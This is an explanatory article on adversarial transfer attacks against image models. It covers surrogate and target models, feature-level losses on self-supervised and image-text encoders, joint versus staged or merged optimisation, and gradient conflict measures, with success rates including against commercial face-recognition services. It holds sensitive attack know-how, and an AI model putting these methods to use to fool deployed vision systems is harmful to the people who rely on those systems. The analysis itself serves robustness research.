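# Combining several feature types in adversarial transfer attacks: joint and independent optimisation, and redundant or conflicting gradients

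## What is a transfer attack, and what counts as a feature type?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually an image, that is too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have documented the effect in neural networks since 2013. The simplest way to find such a change is to follow the model's gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction that most increases the model's error. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, which are hidden in many deployed systems. Some attackers get round this by sending the hidden system many queries and studying the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack needs no queries, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, whose internals are readable, and then presents the finished image to the hidden system.

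The readable model is the *surrogate model* and the hidden one is the *target model* (many papers write "source" and "victim" instead). *Transferability* is how often a perturbation made on surrogates also fools targets. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar images depend partly on the same *features*, the intermediate quantities that a network computes between its input and its answer. If so, disturbing several kinds of feature at once should fool more models. This is plausible, but a test must define "several kinds" carefully because the literature uses the idea in at least four different senses.

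### Budget, example, fooling rate

A perturbation budget, written ε, caps how far any single pixel may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16 allows a change of about 6% of the range; papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, state the attacker's problem in the standard form:

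$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label, f the model and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The condition under the "arg max" is the budget. In a transfer attack, f is the surrogate.

A toy example shows why a perturbation can have a weaker effect on the target than on the surrogate. Suppose an image has three pixels, ε is 10, and each model classifies the image as a cat if a weighted sum of the pixel values exceeds a threshold. The surrogate's weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the target's are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. To lower the surrogate's score as much as ε allows, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels by 10 and brightens the second by 10. The surrogate's score drops by 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points. The target's score changes by −4 − 1 + 2 = −3 points, a smaller drop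 mainly because the two models weight the third pixel with opposite signs. The attack succeeds if the target's score was originally 2 points above its threshold, but fails if it was 5 points above.

The *fooling rate*, or attack success rate, is the percentage of perturbed images that mislead the target. If the attacker perturbs 1,000 images and the target misclassifies 640 of them, the rate is 64%. The formula in the review compares the target's prediction with the true label, so an image that the target already misclassified counts as a success unless the experimenter removed it beforehand. If 40 of the 1,000 images were already misclassified, an attack that did nothing would score 4%.

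Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare for other reasons. Budgets of 8, 10 and 16 are all common. Some researchers score the raw floating-point result, but real image files store whole numbers, so the review recommends saving the image before scoring it. The review's averages for attacks made on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, cover all thirteen models and defences, including ResNet-50 itself, where the rate is often close to 100%.

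An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which is much harder. One method in the benchmark, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients, has an average success rate of 74.0% untargeted and 23.6% targeted, even though the targeted runs had 300 steps instead of 10.

### Iterative attacks and generators

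There are two main ways of producing the perturbation. In an iterative attack, the attacker starts from one image and adjusts its pixels step by step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}$$

The gradient gives a direction for each pixel, the sign function keeps only "up" or "down", α sets the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the budget. With ε = 16 and ten steps, α is typically 1.6.

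Taking more steps fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, but can make it transfer less well to other models. In the benchmark, a single full-size step computed on ResNet-50 fools ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6% of the time. Ten small steps fool ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but VGG-16 only 36.5% and a vision transformer 7.5%. The perturbation has overfitted to the surrogate, exploiting quirks that other models lack. Adding momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths the direction of each step, raises the success rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on the vision transformer. Much of the research on transfer attacks proposes other ways to reduce this overfitting.

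The alternative is to train a second neural network, a *generator*, that turns an image into its perturbed version in a single pass. During training, the attacker feeds the original and perturbed images through the surrogate, computes a loss from the two results, and uses the gradient to update the generator's weights rather than the pixels. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trace the approach to Poursaeed and co-workers, with later versions aimed at transfer between image domains. They trained their own generator, the core of an attack named dSVA, by going once through the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

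An iterative attack can tailor each perturbation to its image, but it needs several gradient computations every time. A generator takes a lot of computation to train and almost none to run on each image, but it has to learn a rule that works across the whole training set. Both methods can use any loss with a usable gradient, including a sum of several losses, so both allow joint optimisation.

### Label losses and feature losses

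The oldest choice of loss looks only at the model's final answer. For a classifier it is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns a low probability $p_y$ to the true label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{label}(x') = -\log p_y(x')$$

A feature loss looks inside the model instead. Write $f_k(x)$ for the features at layer k. The plainest version measures how far the perturbed image's features have moved from the original ones:

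$$\mathcal{L}_{feat}(x') = \left\| f_k(x') - f_k(x) \right\|_2$$

The attacker maximises this distance. Many recent papers instead minimise the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which turns the feature vector away from its original direction. Neither version requires a label, so both work on models trained without labels.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on a specific task with attacks on a network's internal features. The researchers attached a classifier and a segmentation module, which labels every region of an image, to the same pre-trained network, and gave the attacker full access to that network. Before any attack, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time and the segmentation score was 81.4. An attack aimed at segmentation cut that score to 9.2 but left the classifier at 40.6%. An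 attack on the internal features, which used no knowledge of either module, cut the classifier to 0.1% and segmentation to 11.6. When the researchers carried perturbations from one pre-trained network to another, both kinds of attack transferred weakly and without a clear pattern. A feature attack can therefore damage several tasks that share a network without transferring well to other networks.

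In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known early attempt to close that gap, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) for convolutional classifiers. They objected that the plain distance above treats all features alike. Some features respond to the object in the picture, and other models probably have similar ones. Others are noise specific to the surrogate, and distorting them wastes part of the budget.

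FIA sorts the two by weighting. The attacker makes 30 copies of the image, each with a random 30% of its pixels blanked out, and for each copy computes how strongly every feature at layer k supports the true label. Averaging over the copies gives a weight $\bar\Delta_k$ for each feature. The idea is that support from object-related features survives the random blanking while support from noise cancels out. The attacker then minimises

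$$\mathcal{L}_{FIA}(x') = \sum \bar\Delta_k \odot f_k(x')$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. Features that support the right answer go down, and features that count against it go up.

With Inception-v3, a convolutional network, as surrogate and ε = 16, the plain feature distance fooled VGG-16 38.5% of the time, while FIA fooled it 71.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.5% over competing attacks across all surrogates and ordinary target models. Their ablation is more convincing. Weights averaged over the masked copies did better by a wide margin every time than either an unweighted distance or weights from the clean image alone. They also found that middle layers transfer best, which they attribute to early layers capturing basic patterns specific to the data and late layers fitting their own model too closely. FIA gets its weights from the label,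 so it needs a surrogate that can classify, a limitation that matters for later work.

Most of FIA's successors kept its scheme and changed the weights. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues describes versions that update the weights with momentum, mask patches of varying size instead of single pixels, or trace each neuron's contribution along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the review's tests under common settings, the momentum and patch-masking versions improved substantially on FIA. An attack that separates features peculiar to the surrogate from those likely to transfer ranked first, and one that perturbs the features directly and then works back to the pixels ranked second. Other researchers dropped the label and used models trained without labels, most of them vision transformers.

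### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which adapts a design from language processing. The model cuts an image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector, called a *patch token*, and adds information about the patch's position. It also includes one vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, the *class token*, whose final state is used as a summary of the whole image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the common "Base" size.

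In each layer the tokens exchange information through *attention*. The layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

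where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Several such computations, or *heads*, run side by side in every layer. An attacker therefore has more places to aim at than in a convolutional network. A feature loss can use a layer's output tokens, or its queries, keys or values, and the attention weights from the class token to the patches give a rough map of which regions matter.

### Four ways of training

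In *supervised* training, people provide a label for every image and the model learns to predict it. The original ViT was trained this way, with a classifier on top of the class token. A label reduces a photograph to one category, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes supervised models lose useful detail. The other three methods don't use category labels.

*Contrastive* learning starts from the images themselves. SimCLR, described by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two randomly altered views of each image. It trains the model to give those views similar representations and penalises similarity to views of other images in the batch. The attack literature also classes DINO as contrastive, though it fits the label only loosely. In DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging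 Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different crop of the same image. Like SimCLR, DINO trains for agreement between views of one image, but it doesn't use other images as negative examples. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls it non-contrastive for that reason. DINO's attention maps follow the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap score of 45.9 with hand-drawn object masks, against 27.3 for a supervised ViT.

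*Masked image modelling* hides part of an image and trains a model to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which removes a random 75% of the patches, so the main network processes only 49 of 196. A smaller network, discarded after training, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches alone and does not compare two views of an image. The proportion of hidden patches has to be high because neighbouring patches resemble each other, and with only a few missing, a model could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures.

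*Image-text* training replaces the label with a caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training brings matching pairs together in a shared space, where an attacker can measure the distance from an image to a sentence. The loss is contrastive too, but attack papers usually reserve "contrastive" for training on images alone.

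These boundaries are less firm than the labels suggest. DINOv2, a successor to DINO that many researchers now use, adds a masked-patch objective to the original one. The training recipe for its own successor, DINOv3, as *Growing to See* (2026) sets it out, is an explicit sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DINO} + \mathcal{L}_{iBOT} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{KoLeo}$$

The first term compares whole images, the second predicts masked patches, and the third spreads the features out. Both main objectives shape the same network, so an attacker who takes gradients from it draws on two kinds of training, even if it is the only surrogate.

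### Four senses of "feature type"

Papers that combine "different features" may be varying the training paradigm, the modality, the task or the layer.

Training paradigms can be compared most cleanly in models that share an architecture and training images. Pulfer and colleagues' test set includes several such models, all versions of one 85-million-parameter ViT design, trained by DINO, by MAE and by two methods that combine masking with agreement between views. Any difference in how these models respond to a perturbation comes from their training, not their architecture.

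Feature types that differ in modality give the attacker different kinds of target. In a joint image-text space, the attacker can push an image towards another image or towards a sentence, using the same surrogate. Feature types that differ by task also share a network, but the loss comes from different modules on top of it, such as the classifier and segmentation module mentioned above. Layer is the narrowest distinction, because the features come from different depths of one model with one training history. Some researchers divide features further, treating the keys and queries of a single layer as separate targets.

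The senses of "feature type" overlap in practice. CLIP and DINO differ in paradigm, modality and training data, so a gain from combining them has at least three possible explanations.

Using several architectures is different from using several paradigms, modalities or tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran FIA on an ensemble of four surrogates (ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19), which differ in architecture but are all supervised convolutional classifiers trained for the same task. A study can easily change more than one of these at once. If it adds a masked-image transformer to a supervised convolutional network and transfer improves, the cause might be the new paradigm, the new architecture or simply the presence of a second model.

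*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) suggests how to separate the effects of architecture and training paradigm. It compares attacks among supervised ViTs, DINO-trained ViTs and a ResNet-50. The transformers withstood perturbations from the ResNet better than those from other transformers, which is an effect of architecture. Self-supervised training made transfer between the two architectures easier in both directions, which is an effect of training paradigm.

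### Where these attacks sit among the known families

The review by Wang and colleagues sorts transfer attacks into six families, according to which part of the procedure the attacker modifies.

| Family | What the attacker modifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How gradients turn into steps | Momentum |
| Input transformation | The image, before the surrogate processes it | Random resizing and padding |
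| Advanced objective | The loss | FIA |
| Model-related | The surrogate's forward or backward pass | More gradient through shortcut connections |
| Ensemble-based | The set of surrogates | Averaging the losses of several models |
| Generation-based | The means of producing the perturbation | A trained generator |

Feature losses belong mostly to the third family. Ensembles have their own family, in which equal-weight averaging does worse than the better adaptive schemes. An attack on several feature types can fall into three families at once. For example, dSVA has a feature loss, two surrogates and a generator. The review reasonably files it under generators, but its classification does not distinguish attacks by the kind of feature they target.

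This limits what the benchmark can show. The reviewers advise comparing attacks within a family and do not test combinations across families. They also found that several published attacks do not beat older methods of the same family under the same settings, so a paper's claim to be the state of the art may depend more on which attacks it chose for comparison than on its method. If an attack such as dSVA scores well against other generators, that cannot show whether the second feature type caused the improvement or whether any second surrogate would have helped as much. Finding out requires experiments that change only the feature losses and keep the generator, the architecture and the budget fixed.

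## What is the difference between joint and independent optimisation?

Such an experiment also requires choosing how to combine the losses. Joint optimisation makes one perturbation, or trains one generator, using several feature losses at once. Independent optimisation optimises each loss separately, then merges the results or picks one. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) uses "independently" in a different sense, to describe tuning the starting perturbation, the perturbation itself and the surrogate's parameters one by one, which is unrelated to the number of feature types.

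### Five procedures

An attacker with two losses, such as one on DINO's features and one on MAE's, can use them in at least five ways.

1. A weighted sum. The attacker computes both losses on the current image, adds them with chosen weights, takes the gradient of the total, moves the pixels once and repeats. dSVA trains its generator on such a sum, $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{DINO} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{MAE}$, and Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5.
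2. Alternation. The attacker moves the pixels using the first loss alone, computes the second loss on the image that results, moves the pixels again, and keeps switching.
3. Staged optimisation. The attacker runs a complete attack on the first loss, then starts a second attack from the finished image, often with part of the budget held back for it.
4. Merging at the end. The attacker runs two complete attacks from the original image, adds or averages the two perturbations, and clips the result to the budget.
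5. Keeping the best. The attacker again runs two complete attacks, but uses only the one that works better.

The weighted sum is clearly joint and the last two are clearly independent. Alternation usually counts as joint, because both losses shape the same image throughout. Staged optimisation is in between, because the second attack depends on the first but not vice versa.

### Where the gradients are computed

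The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\left(w_1\mathcal{L}_1 + w_2\mathcal{L}_2\right) = w_1\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_1 + w_2\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_2$$

At any given image, adding the losses and computing one gradient gives the same result as computing two gradients and adding them. Joint optimisation differs from merging mainly in the image at which each gradient is computed. A joint attack computes both at the same, already altered image $x_t$. Two independent attacks start from the same original but work on different images after the first step, so neither gradient reflects the other attack's changes to the pixels.

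A joint attack can shift its effort from one model to another as it runs. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) discusses a loss that falls to zero once a model misclassifies the image. If an attacker adds up such losses for two models and the first is fooled after four of ten steps, its gradient becomes zero and the other six steps all go towards fooling the second. A separate attack on the second model doesn't benefit when the first is fooled early, and merging the two separate results may undo part of either.

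The identity holds for sums of losses. With classifiers, an attacker can also average the models' predicted probabilities, or the raw scores (*logits*) used to compute them, and take a single loss from the average. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) describes all three versions. Averaging probabilities changes the effective weights. If $p_k$ is the probability that model k gives the true label, its loss gradient is weighted in proportion to $w_k p_k$. When all $w_k$ are equal, a model that is 90% sure of the right answer gets nine times the weight of one that is 10% sure. This may explain why *What's in the box?!* (2021) found that averaging the models' gradients worked less well than taking the gradient of one ensemble loss. The two methods would have given the same gradient if the ensemble loss had been a plain average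 of the models' losses.

Experimental results differ on whether it is best to combine losses, probabilities or logits. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), where the attacker adjusts the weights to steer the perturbation towards a particular target, a weighted sum of losses did better than weighted probabilities or logits. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) ranked logits first and losses last. For most attacks on self-supervised features, the sum of losses is the natural choice, because DINO and MAE have no common list of classes over which to average.

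Alternating between two losses differs from summing them in two ways. The second gradient is computed on the image the first step has changed. The sign function is also applied to each gradient separately, so both losses move the pixels by the same amount however large their gradients are. Suppose that at one pixel the first gradient is +5 and the second is −0.1. An equally weighted sum moves the pixel up, while alternation moves it up and then, if the second gradient keeps its sign, back down. *TREND* (2020) calls the sum's outcome "gradient domination", meaning that one model's gradient is so large that it decides the direction of the average.

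Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using four convolutional surrogates and four different target models. The best parallel combination had a success rate of 82.3%. Attacking the surrogates one after another reached 85.2%, and shuffling their order raised that to 87.8%. They suggest that a greedy attack on one model at a time makes faster progress when there are few steps. Their sequential attack visits every surrogate in each iteration, so it probably also updated the pixels more often. All four surrogates were supervised classifiers, so the result may not carry over to losses on different feature types.

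### Merging two finished perturbations

Merging two perturbations can cancel part of both. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each uses the whole budget, +ε or −ε, at every pixel, and the attacker adds them and clips the result. The sum is ±2ε where the signs agree, which clipping reduces to ±ε, and zero where they differ. If the signs agree at 50% of the pixels, as they would by chance, the other half of the pixels return to their original values. For perturbations of this kind, 50% agreement is equivalent to a cosine of zero. Averaging the perturbations gives the same result as adding and clipping them.

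A four-pixel example shows how this affects the attack. Let ε be 10, let the gradient of the first loss be (3, 1, −2, 1) and that of the second be (1, 2, 1, −3), and assume each loss is linear over this range.

| Perturbation | Pixel changes | Rise in first loss | Rise in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first loss only | +10, +10, −10, +10 | 70 | −10 |
| Against the second loss only | +10, +10, +10, −10 | 10 | 70 |
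| The two merged | +10, +10, 0, 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Joint, using the summed gradient | +10, +10, −10, −10 | 50 | 50 |

Each separate attack raises its own loss well but barely changes the other. The merged perturbation does not use the two pixels where the two attacks disagree. The joint attack does, following the larger gradient at each, and here it raises both losses more than the merged perturbation. In general, as long as the straight-line assumption holds, no perturbation within the budget raises the equally weighted sum of the losses more than the joint one.

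But these losses are measured on the surrogates. Merging keeps only the pixels that both attacks moved in the same direction, and such changes might be more likely to fool a third model. One of the attacks in *TREND* uses the same selection, keeping at every step only the directions on which all the models' gradients agree. However, it recomputes those gradients at a shared image, so a pixel it leaves unchanged in one step can still change in the next, whereas merging discards the pixel permanently.

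Real perturbations also cancel less completely. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way. One that moves up seven times and down three ends at +6.4, and merging it with a pixel at −3.2 leaves +3.2. Unequal weights also reduce the cancellation, but favour one attack. How much transfer merging loses therefore has to be measured. The dSVA experiments don't measure it, because Wu and colleagues compare their joint generator with a DINO-only and an MAE-only generator, but not with the merged output of those two.

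### Alternating between tasks: Sibling-Attack

Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, compared alternation with a plain sum, using two tasks as the feature types. These were face recognition and attribute recognition, in which a model predicts facial attributes from a photograph. The attack aims to alter a photograph of one person so that a face-recognition model matches it to another. The surrogate has one shared encoder that splits into a recognition branch and an attribute branch. In each branch, the attacker tries to minimise a loss equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the features of the altered face and those of the victim's face.

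In each iteration, the attack takes several steps on one branch (four in the main experiments). It then passes each intermediate image through the other branch and collects a gradient. The final step follows the latest gradient, with the earlier ones added at a small weight to damp oscillation between the tasks. The published formulas also give each branch its own multiplier, but they place it inside the sign function, where a positive constant has no effect, so as written, a step on either branch moves the pixels equally far.

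Li and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the attack's success on 1,000 pairs of faces from a standard dataset, with a large perturbation budget of 40/255. They targeted two open models and the then-current versions of two commercial services.

| Version | IR50 | ResNet101 | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged losses | 80.9 | 92.2 | 69.8 | 37.2 |
| With a shared encoder | 97.6 | 96.8 | 77.4 | 45.4 |
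| With alternation | 98.3 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 |
| With gradient history | 98.7 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 59.3 |

The closest comparison of alternation with plain joint optimisation is between the second and third rows. The third row is higher by 0.7 and 1.6 points on the open models, where there was little room for improvement, and by 18.1 and 5.8 points on the services. On the open models, the shared encoder added far more than alternation did, so how attackers build the surrogate can matter more than how they combine the gradients.

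The rows also differ in computation. Averaging needs two task gradients and one pixel update per iteration, while the full method needs eight gradients and five updates. Li and colleagues describe no adjustment for this difference. The extra updates probably don't account for the whole gain, because 200 iterations with steps of 2/255 already let the averaging attack move pixels much further than the budget allows. Testing the averaging attack with as many gradients would have shown whether they do.

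The second task's contribution is harder to isolate. In one comparison, Li and colleagues report a 97.6% success rate on IR50 for recognition plus attributes, against 75.8% for two recognition models. The 75.8% matches their result for one particular pair of recognition models, and a different pair reached 89.3%. Before they added the shared encoder, the averaged attack on recognition and attributes reached 80.9% on IR50, which is below that better pair, though it scored above the pair on the other three targets. Not every related task helped, since pairing recognition with facial landmark detection lowered the rate on IR50 to 52.0%.

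### One task, then the other: staged aggregation

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which plain joint optimisation failed. The goal was to alter one image so that it misled both the original CLIP, which had to find the matching caption, and DenseCLIP, an object detector derived from it. Optimising the two losses together cut the detector's accuracy from 24.0 to zero, but CLIP still ranked the right caption first 39.1% of the time, down from 46.2%. Attacking the detector alone gave almost the same results.

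Their method, MT-AdvCLIP, splits a budget of 8/255 in two. The attacker first runs ten steps against the detector with a limit of 6/255. Starting from that image, a second run of ten steps may change each pixel by a further 2/255, and pushes CLIP's probabilities over the candidate captions away from their original values. Detection accuracy dropped to 5.1 and caption retrieval to 0.24%. As percentages of the original accuracy lost, the figures are:

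| Attack | Detection | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 15.8 | 99.8 |
| Detector only | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Joint optimisation | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Staged | 78.8 | 99.5 |

So the staged attack did about a fifth less damage to the detector but disabled CLIP almost completely. When ZegCLIP, a segmentation model, replaced the detector, the staged attack removed 74.9% of segmentation accuracy and 91.7% of retrieval accuracy.

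The order of the stages made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues kept the 6:2 split but attacked CLIP first, the loss in retrieval fell to 14.5%. They explain that later perturbations interfere with earlier ones and that perturbations from the detector are more robust. The size of each stage's budget may be enough to explain the result. A second stage limited to 2/255 can move a pixel from +6 to +4 but can't reverse its sign, whereas a second stage with 6/255 can move a pixel from +2 to −4 and wipe out the first attack. In another test, CLIP lost 99.8% of its retrieval accuracy with only 2/255 for each stage. The staged attack may therefore owe much of its success to reserving 2/255 for CLIP in the second stage.

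They attribute the joint attack's failure to conflict between the gradients, with the detector's dominating, but report no cosine values. Conflict and domination are separate problems. If the detector's gradient is much larger, reweighting or rescaling the two gradients might make the plain sum work. The paper does not state the weights used, so the joint attack may have been weaker than it needed to be.

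The reported numbers are not entirely consistent. A second table gives 89.8% instead of 78.8% for detection under the same staged settings, and 0.0% instead of 15.7% for retrieval under joint optimisation. The lower detection figure fits the reported accuracies. The abstract reports an average improvement of more than 39%, which matches the difference between the staged average of 89.15% and the average of a joint attack that scores 100% and 0%. With 15.7% in place of zero, the gain is about 31 points. Either gain would be large, but neither is evidence of transfer to unseen models, since the attacker used gradients from both models on which the attack was scored.

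### Controls for a fair comparison

All the attacks should use the same surrogates. The comparison also needs an attack on two surrogates of the same feature type, to rule out the possibility that any second model would bring the same gain. The choice of the extra surrogate matters, since two pairs of face-recognition models gave results of 75.8% and 89.3%.

A fair comparison of joint and independent optimisation must apply the perturbation budget to the final image, after any merging and clipping. Both methods should also submit the same number of versions of each image to the target. If two separate attacks each fool the target on 60% of images, and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them succeeds on 84%. Counting an image as fooled when either version works therefore gives independent optimisation two attempts per image and joint optimisation only one.

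Matching the number of gradient evaluations takes some care, because the procedures spend them differently. With two losses and 20 gradients in total:

| Procedure | Gradients per pixel update | Pixel updates |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 10 |
| Alternation, one step each | 1 | 20 |
| Staged, ten steps each | 1 | 20 |
| Merging, or keeping the best | 1 | 10 in each of two runs |

Procedures that compute the same number of gradients can still make different numbers of updates, which can itself affect the results. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the settings of the basic iterative attack raised its average success rate from 36.1% to 51.6%. The best number of steps also differed between attacks, so each procedure needs its own tuning of step size and step count, with equal effort for all. Update counts can also differ when training generators. In the dSVA experiments, the joint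 generator took about seven hours to train, compared with four for each single-feature version. It also used batches of 22 images instead of 32, so it made roughly 45% more weight updates in its single pass through the data.

Finally, every attack should be tested on the same target models, none of which the attacker has used for gradients or tuning. This matters most when single-feature attacks are optimised separately and only the best is kept. The DINO-only generator did better than the MAE-only generator against MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention (78.8% to 56.6%), but worse against ResNet-50 (57.6% to 78.1%). An experimenter who picks the winner separately for each target is using results that a transfer attacker wouldn't have. Choosing a joint attack's weights by its fooling rate on the test targets gives it a similar advantage, so both choices should be made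 on a separate set of models.

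## When do two gradients duplicate each other, and when do they conflict?

In the four-pixel example above, the gradients of the two losses were (3, 1, −2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, −3). Multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up gives 3 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 0, so they are perpendicular, and a small step along either one leaves the other loss unchanged. Two gradients can also point the same way, in which case the second adds nothing to the first, or opposite ways, so that progress on one loss undoes progress on the other. The cosine of the angle between them places any pair on this scale, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite):

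$$c = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

### Progress on both losses at once

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the attacker takes a step of length 1 along their sum. The sum has length $\sqrt{2+2c}$, and its product with either gradient is 1 + c. For a small enough step size, each loss therefore rises in proportion to

$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

where 1 is the rise from a step along that loss's own gradient. The value is 1 for identical gradients, 0.71 for perpendicular ones and 0.63 at c = −0.2. It shrinks to 0 as c approaches −1, where the gradients cancel and no joint direction is left.

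A unit step along $g_1 + g_2$ makes the smaller of the two losses' rises as large as possible. For any unit step, the two rises add up to the dot product of the step with $g_1 + g_2$, which is at most the length of that sum, $\sqrt{2+2c}$. The smaller rise is therefore at most half of $\sqrt{2+2c}$, which is the rise that the step along $g_1 + g_2$ gives each loss.

Mild conflict weakens a joint attack only slightly. Going from perpendicular gradients to c = −0.2 lowers the rise in each loss from 0.71 to 0.63. An attacker who followed only the first gradient would raise the first loss by 1 but lower the second by 0.2.

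### Counting directions, and what "redundant" means

With more than two gradients it helps to collect all the pairwise products in a table, the *Gram matrix*. For two gradients of length 1 it is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 + c, which belongs to the sum of the gradients, and 1 − c, which belongs to their difference. If one eigenvalue is close to zero, both gradients lie almost on a single line. The *participation ratio*, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes as a softer version of a matrix's rank, turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of directions:

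$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2} = \frac{4}{(1+c)^2+(1-c)^2} = \frac{2}{1+c^2}$$

The formula counts perpendicular gradients as two directions and parallel gradients as one. It squares c, so it gives 1.6 for both c = 0.5 and c = −0.5. Reversing one gradient only swaps the two eigenvalues. The count can't distinguish duplication from opposition, so an experimenter also has to report the sign of c.

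*Gradient diversity* does depend on the sign. It divides the sum of the squared lengths by the squared length of the sum:

$$\Delta = \frac{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}$$

For two gradients of length 1 this equals 1/(1 + c).

| Cosine c | Rise in each loss, step along the sum | Rise in second loss, step along first gradient | Effective directions | Gradient diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
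| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | −0.2 | 1.92 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | infinite |

We informally call two gradients "redundant" when they point in nearly the same direction, so the second adds computation but little new information. This description has no natural cut-off. Even at c = 0.9, the part of the second gradient that is perpendicular to the first has 44% of the second gradient's full length.

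Attack papers don't seem to share a formal definition of redundant or conflicting gradients. The closest definitions come from research on training language models. *SALT* (2026) measures "gradient redundancy" with the participation ratio, and adds a signed measure because a low ratio could come from either agreement or cancellation. *GIFT* (2026) uses gradient diversity as a redundancy measure. For n gradients, it is 1/n when all are identical, 1 when they are mutually perpendicular, and above 1 only when they partly cancel. This measure goes back to *Gradient Diversity* (2017), where it helps determine how large a training batch can usefully be. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) instead uses one minus the average cosine, so that a few very large gradients don't dominate the result. These papers compare the gradients of different training examples with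 respect to a model's weights, whereas an iterative attack uses gradients with respect to pixels. The algebra carries over, but their findings about which values are desirable may not.

When an attack trains a generator, the cosine between two loss gradients can differ between pixel space and weight space. If g is a loss's gradient with respect to the generator's output pixels, and J is the Jacobian of those pixels with respect to the weights, then the gradient that updates the weights is $J^\top g$. Two gradients that are perpendicular in pixel space can still conflict in weight space, because the generator may be unable to change some groups of pixels separately.

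### Small cosines, unequal lengths and signs

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the standard deviation is about 0.0026. Even a cosine as small as 0.02 is therefore almost eight standard deviations from zero.

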